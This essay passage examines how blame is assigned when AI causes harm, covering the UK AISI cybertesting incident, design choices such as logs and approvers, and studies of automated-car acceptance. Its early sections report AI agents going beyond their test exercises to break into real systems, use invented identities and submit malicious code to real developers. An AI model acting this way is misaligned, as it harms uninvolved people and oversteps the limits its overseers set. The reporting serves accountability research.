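In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". This draws attention to the test rather than the model. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which looks at what the incident reveals about the model.

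Outside experts disagreed about AISI's role. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

In YouGov's British poll about similar incidents, respondents most often chose the company that built and deployed the system. That answer doesn't fit this case, because a company built the model but a government body deployed it.

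### Action logs

AISI could count the actions because it had a transcript of every run. It then searched about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts of the incident. AISI is also sharing them with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An outside reviewer matters because AISI and Anthropic each have an interest in who is blamed.

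Logs also let investigators correct their own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three other incidents, in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It said the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After studying the transcripts more closely, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this belief, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a fourth incident, which staff found while gathering material for METR.

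Besides the agent's own stated reasons, a useful log needs to record what the agent did, what information it had at the time, and who gave it which instructions and permissions.

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether logs change whom people blame, but experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that logs could. In those experiments, people held a human more responsible for an unexplained mistake when the human's teammate was an AI. A log showing that the AI had made the mistake would leave less room for guessing. Logs can clear people, but they can also incriminate them, as Vasquez's phone records did.

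### An approver who can refuse

The maintainer who rejected the malicious code had the authority to do so. AISI points out that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had been busier and accepted the code, the approval would have been in the maintainer's name, and the maintainer might have become a moral crumple zone.

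Companies often respond to worries about AI by having a person approve its decisions. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing, saying that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

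Even if UnitedHealth is right, how much blame the named reviewers deserve still depends on how long they had for each case, what they could see and what happened to reviewers who often overruled the tool. A company that wants to hold its approvers fairly accountable should record these things with each approval. It should also look at how often they refuse, since someone who has approved thousands of actions in a row may not be checking them.

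Evidence from cars suggests that having no time to check would not reduce the blame an approver receives, since people seem to excuse only those who have no duty to intervene. People will therefore probably blame anyone with the title of approver, even if the approval is a formality. Time and authority make the blame fairer and give the approver a real chance of preventing the harm.

### Naming the developer and the deployer

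People can blame a company only if they know it was involved, as they did with the negligent developer in Carro and Lagnado's bank robbery story.

A British team found that using an AI doesn't necessarily protect its developer from blame. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, told 298 people about a patient who harms herself after talking to either an AI therapist or a human on a helpline. Participants rated how much blame three parties deserved: the therapist, the person who designed the AI or trained the human, and the clinician who recommended the service. They blamed an uncaring human therapist more than the other two parties. When the therapist was an uncaring AI, their ratings of the three parties did not differ reliably.

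Participants blamed the AI and the human therapist similarly, so the main difference was that they blamed the people around the AI more. However, the story always named the developer. To find out how much this affects blame, researchers would have to compare the story with a version that mentions only the AI.

In real cases, how people learn who is behind an agent also matters. Mythos 5 used invented identities, and AISI had to work with the software platform GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would not have helped those users, since the agent could have ignored it. Deployers would need to attach the identification to the agent's accounts in a way the agent can't change.

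### Human-like language

If people blame machines because the machines seem human, one remedy is to describe them in less human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording matters. The 815 participants in the United States each read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Most read about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version referred to how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them".

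Before and after reading, participants saw short stories about harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible. The researchers compared how the rankings changed in the two groups.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. The combined data for both kinds of AI favoured "no effect" over "some effect" for all three parties. For language models alone, the result was clear for the developer or deployer but inconclusive for the user and the AI.

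Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. They came to see AI's effect on society as much more negative, but their rankings of the user and the developer or deployer hardly changed. Perhaps a short text can't easily change people's views about responsibility. Or the rankings may have been too coarse to show a change, because someone can blame the AI more than before and still put it last.

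The articles described AI in general, so the study doesn't show what happens when the agent that caused the harm talks like a person. That may matter more, since Joo found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI assigned it more of the responsibility. Hou and colleagues also offered "developer or deployer" as one option, so they could not detect blame shifting between the two. In the AISI case, that would be a shift between Anthropic and AISI.

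### Failure messages

A failure message can give someone a duty to act as well as inform them. In Tempe, the alarm sounded far too late for Vasquez to prevent the crash. A warning that late does little for safety, but it lets a company say it alerted the driver. Developers should therefore log when each message appeared and how long the person had to respond.

Agents also need a way to report that they can't finish a task. In the fourth incident that Anthropic found, an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the exercise. A deployer who sets an impossible task and gives the agent no way to stop is more responsible for what the agent does next.

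There is little evidence about how the wording of an error message affects blame. Ordinary explanations made no overall difference to blame in the experiments by Lima and colleagues, so a bland message that "the system made an error" may have little effect. A more informative test would compare it with a message that names the company and describes what it is doing to put things right.

### Public blame as a diagnostic signal

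Killoran and Park think that institutions should learn from people who blame an AI, even though they believe an AI can't be morally responsible. They distinguish three kinds of complaint:

- Ignorance: people say that they don't know how the system works, which suggests that its makers or deployers have explained too little.
- Diminished control: people say that they couldn't change what the system decided, which suggests that it has taken over too much authority from humans.
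- Condemnation: people say that the system should never have been able to do such a thing, which suggests that its design or use has broken a shared moral rule.

Social scientists have more often treated blaming a computer as scapegoating, because it draws attention away from the engineers and executives who made the decisions. Killoran and Park accept this danger but reply that dismissing the complaint as irrational also discards information about what went wrong.

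Feier and colleagues summarise the philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld's argument that the wish to punish can't justify retribution for harm caused by machines, because machines are not fit targets for moral blame. On this view, people mainly need to control the impulse to punish. Feier and colleagues mention that after Herzberg's death, some people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash. One can agree with Kraaijeveld that this was wrong and still want to know, as Killoran and Park do, what the attackers thought the companies had done.

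A more practical problem is that blame can point to the wrong cause. After Three Mile Island, a regulator who relied on the headlines would have retrained the operators and left the control room as it was. People who refuse to blame a machine at all would provide no signal about the AI. Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether each kind of complaint corresponds to the failure they assign to it. Complaints are a good reason to open an investigation, but investigators should base their findings on the logs.

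### Which choices need local testing

Researchers don't seem to have tested any of these five design choices in more than one country as a way of changing blame. The table lists the closest evidence.

| Design choice | Closest evidence about blame or responsibility | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | People hold the human more responsible when nobody knows who made the mistake (Nyilasy and colleagues) | United States |
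| Approver with time and authority | People hold a passenger less responsible than a supervisor (Zhai, Wang and Liu) | China and South Korea |
| Named developer and deployer | People blame a negligent developer most (Carro and Lagnado) | United Kingdom and United States, pooled |
| Limits on human-like language | The wording of articles about AI has little or no immediate effect (Hou and colleagues) | United States |
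| Failure messages | Ordinary explanations have no overall effect (Lima and colleagues) | United States |

Companies can keep logs and identify who built and deployed an agent without waiting for such tests. Investigators in every country need this information, however the public interprets it.

The other choices depend more on how people react, so companies should test them locally. An approver's rank may matter more in some countries than in others, as it did in the experiment by Willemsen and colleagues. If a message says that a manager accepts responsibility, Japanese readers could take it as an admission of fault, because *sekinin* is ambiguous. Hou and colleagues recruited only people in the United States whose main language was English, partly to avoid cultural differences. Their result may not hold in Japan, where people in the chute experiment were more willing to attribute feelings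 to robots.

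## Blame and public acceptance of deployment

Companies can deploy automated cars and AI agents only if people are willing to use them and the authorities allow it. Blame could affect both, because someone who expects to be blamed for an automated car's mistakes has a reason not to buy one, and voters who blame a manufacturer for a death may want its cars off the road. Attitudes could also affect blame, since people who already dislike a technology may be quicker to blame it.

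### When the authorities blame the wrong party

The most direct evidence comes from China. Liu, Du and Li (2021), in *Psychological consequences of legal responsibility misattribution associated with automated vehicles*, described a crash like the one in Tempe to 1,524 participants. The participants chose how to divide liability between the driver and the manufacturer from five options, ranging from all on the driver to none. The researchers then told them the authorities' decision, which had been picked at random from the same five options. Finally, the participants answered questions about the decision, the crash and automated cars, including whether they would buy one.

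Slightly more than half of participants wanted the driver to bear full or primary liability. When the authorities assigned the driver or the manufacturer more liability than a participant wanted, that participant answered more negatively. The effect was larger when the driver was the one overburdened.

Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo (2023) found in *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution on Intention to Buy* that participants were less willing to buy an automated car if the authorities had put more liability on the driver for a crash than the participants would have. Putting less on the driver had no significant effect. Lower trust, stronger negative feelings and lower acceptance of the crash statistically accounted for the drop in willingness to buy.

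The two papers share an author, a crash story, a procedure and the number of participants, so they probably analyse the same answers and should count as one experiment. Their findings also conflict less than they seem to, because Liu, Du and Li describe a range of responses, and overburdening the manufacturer may affect some of these more than it affects buying.

Buyers plausibly care more about unfairness to the driver because they would be the driver. Another possible explanation is that people who want the manufacturer to pay may like automated cars less to begin with, and they were also more likely to see the authorities overburden the driver. The table shows why they were more likely to see this, assuming that each decision was equally likely.

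| Liability the participant wants the driver to bear | Chance that the authorities put more on the driver | Chance that they agree | Chance that they put less on the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Primary | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Half | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Secondary | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| None | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The safest comparison is therefore between people who wanted the same division of liability, because only chance determined which decision they read about.

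Even that comparison would concern the authorities' decision rather than the participants' own blame. It could show that people turn against a technology when they think the law has treated someone unfairly, but not that people who blame AI more want it less. Liu, Du and Li conclude that lawmakers shouldn't ignore public opinion, but their participants were so divided that any single rule would have seemed wrong to many of them.

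Liu and Du's earlier experiment has a similar limitation. Participants blamed automation more than a human driver for the same harm and, according to the Society for Risk Analysis, also found the crash less acceptable when automation caused it. Both judgements changed with the cause of the crash, so the experiment does not show that the extra blame made the crash less acceptable.

### How much safer a self-driving car has to be

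People may also reject automated cars because they require them to be safer than human-driven ones. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent surveyed 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China to estimate how much safer. Each participant considered either human-driven or self-driving cars and said whether various levels of risk were acceptable, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers used the answers to calculate the level of risk that a given share of participants would accept.

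| Deaths a year per 100,000 people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to half the participants, human-driven cars | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Acceptable to half the participants, self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Actual road deaths | 8.5 | 18.8 |

By this measure, self-driving cars would have to be about 4.5 times as safe as human-driven ones in South Korea and 4.2 times as safe in China. The ratios averaged 5.5 and 4.7 over a wider range of acceptance rates. They were lower for injuries (4.0 and 2.4) and for property damage (3.5 in both countries).

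For both kinds of car, Chinese participants accepted only about a fifth of the risk that Korean participants did, so the two groups differed mostly in how much risk they accepted overall. The researchers don't report a test of whether the ratio of accepted risk between the two kinds of car differs by country. Neither sample is representative, because interviewers found participants in places such as parks and shopping malls.

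The bottom row of the table is a reason not to treat these ratios as conditions for using a car. Real roads in South Korea were about 8 times as deadly as half the participants would accept from human drivers, and those in China were about 90 times as deadly, yet people in both countries travel on them every day. Most people also find it hard to judge such small numbers.

In two further experiments, 292 students in China and 273 in South Korea imagined taking a taxi driven by either a human or a machine, each as safe as the average human driver. In both countries, students trusted the self-driving taxi less, feared it more and found its risk less acceptable. Lower trust statistically accounted for the difference in acceptable risk, while fear did not. Fear mattered more in the Korean students' answers about whether they would ride. Another 120 Koreans read that the self-driving taxi was five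 times as safe as a human driver. They accepted its risk about as readily as the earlier group had accepted the human driver's, but they still feared it more.

Nobody in these experiments had caused harm, and the researchers did not ask about blame. People can therefore demand more safety from a machine without blaming it.

### Waymo's freeway ban

On reported crash rates, Waymo's robotaxis come close to the standard that the Chinese and Korean participants set. Waymo says its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), which would make them about 5.6 times as safe. Over 271 million miles, this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed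 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found a smaller advantage. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of about 3.2.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone.

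Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May over the same problem. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the company told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen of these incidents, and that its cars were returning to freeways by late July. After California banned its cars from freeways in November, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

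The ban can be consistent with the injury record, because a car can be safer than a human on average and still handle one situation badly. One mistake in a closed lane with workers in it could kill several people. The DMV also left Waymo free to carry passengers on city streets. By contrast, another company, Cruise, has lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

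The ban is not clear evidence that blame reduces acceptance either, because the DMV said it acted because of what the cars might do next. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Public anger over the video may have put pressure on the DMV, but the agency would have had grounds to act without it. The case does show that a company with a good average record can still lose permission if it fails to correct a known fault.

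### Companies that seem accountable

If people want someone to answer for an AI system's mistakes, a company might win them over by promising to do so. Xu and Dong (2026), in *The responsibility to inform*, tested a similar idea with 270 people in the United States and 275 in China. Participants read a blog post by a fictional company, BrightPathAI. One version described the company's training data, the limits of its product, user forums, an independent ethics board and a way to appeal. The other made vague promises about responsible innovation.

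The detailed post made people more willing to use the company's product, by roughly 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 1.4 in China. How accountable the company seemed statistically explained part of this effect (0.26 points in the United States and 0.39 in China), and how much useful information people thought they had received explained more of it (0.55 and 0.91).

This is good evidence that the detailed post as a whole changed people's attitudes. The evidence that accountability changed them is weaker, because the researchers did not vary it separately. Someone who liked the detailed post may have rated the company higher on everything. Accountability here means being open about problems and accepting oversight. BrightPathAI had not harmed anyone, so participants had nothing to blame it for.

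The two accountability effects are so similar that the difference between them could easily be chance. Another result looks more like a difference between the countries. Before reading the post, participants said how much of the responsibility for governing AI lies with businesses rather than others. Americans who put less of this responsibility on businesses were more impressed by the information in the detailed post. In China the relationship was in the opposite direction but was not statistically significant.

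Xu and Dong treat this as an effect that appeared only in the United States. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the two patterns differ (p is about 0.005), though this is one of many possible comparisons. The samples were also very different. The American sample matched the national population by age, gender and ethnicity and had an average age of 46. The Chinese sample was a convenience sample with an average age of 32, and 93 percent of its participants had a degree.

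### Patients and doctors

Medical surveys show that people can worry about accountability and still be fairly open to AI. In *Changes in the acceptance of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Suzuki, Tamori and colleagues (2026) asked Japanese doctors and members of the public the same questions in 2018 and 2025 about AI that diagnoses patients and plans treatment without a doctor.

| Average answer, from 1 to 5 | Public, 2018 | Public, 2025 | Doctors, 2018 | Doctors, 2025 |
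|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to use medical AI | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.54 |
| Concerned about who would be accountable for an accident | 3.93 | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

None of these changes was statistically significant, although chatbots became commonplace in between. Concern about accountability and data leaks was only weakly related to personal acceptance of medical AI (a correlation of −0.18), so it could account for about 3 percent of the variation in acceptance. This assumes that higher scores mean more concern. The results are hard to make sense of otherwise, although the article says the researchers reversed the scoring of some questions.

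*Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* (Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 470 people in Europe with serious heart disease, including 210 in Germany, 145 in the UK and 86 in the Netherlands. The questions were about deciding whether to implant a defibrillator, a device that can restart a normal heartbeat. Patients generally welcomed AI as an aid to the decision if the process was transparent and they stayed involved, but they broadly rejected letting AI decide alone.

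Patients might reject this because nobody would be answerable for a mistake, but they might also doubt the AI's accuracy or want to talk to a doctor. They were more willing to delegate the decision to a "personalised risk prediction" model than to "AI", even though such a model can use AI. The name may therefore matter as well as what the system does. Patients volunteered through heart charities, self-help groups and online networks, so the results may not represent heart patients in these countries.

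### National trust and national blame

Trust in AI varies widely between countries. In a 47-country survey that the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published in 2025, 46 percent of people were willing to trust AI systems, with 57 percent in emerging economies and 39 percent in advanced ones. YouGov found that Indians were less likely than the British to hold a company responsible for its chatbot's mistakes, but its results on blame may not be directly comparable with these figures on trust.

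Even if countries with more trust in AI did blame companies less, this would not show that blame reduces trust. Trust might make people more forgiving, or a third factor, such as favourable news coverage or a younger population, could affect both.

National averages can even hide the opposite relationship among individuals, as these invented figures show.

| Invented example | Share who trust AI | Average blame from people who trust AI | Average blame from people who don't | National average |
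|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| Country B | 20% | 70 | 60 | 62 |

People in Country A trust AI more and blame it less than people in Country B. But within each country, people who trust AI more also blame it more, perhaps because they expected better of it. A researcher who saw only the national averages would wrongly conclude that people who trust AI more blame it less.

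### Testing whether blame itself matters

The liability experiment gives some evidence that an official decision people consider unfair makes them less willing to buy an automated car, at least in China. None of these studies varied how much people blamed an AI system or its developer and then measured whether they would accept the system, so the link between blame and acceptance is still only an association.

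The effect of blame on public acceptance is difficult to test because most facts that increase blame also give people a sensible reason to avoid the technology. If a developer ignored a warning about a self-driving car's brakes, people may refuse to ride in the car because they condemn the developer or because they don't want to crash. To separate these motives, researchers could describe a fatal crash and say that another company has since taken over the cars, fixed the fault and had independent engineers confirm how safe they are. Half the participants would learn that the original developer had ignored a warning, and the other half that nobody could have foreseen the fault.

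If participants still objected more to the cars whose original developer had ignored the warning, blame would be the more likely explanation, because the future risk would be the same. Researchers could also offer participants a choice between a real robotaxi ride and a small payment, since people don't always do what they say they would. Running the experiment in several countries would show whether blame affects acceptance more in some than in others.
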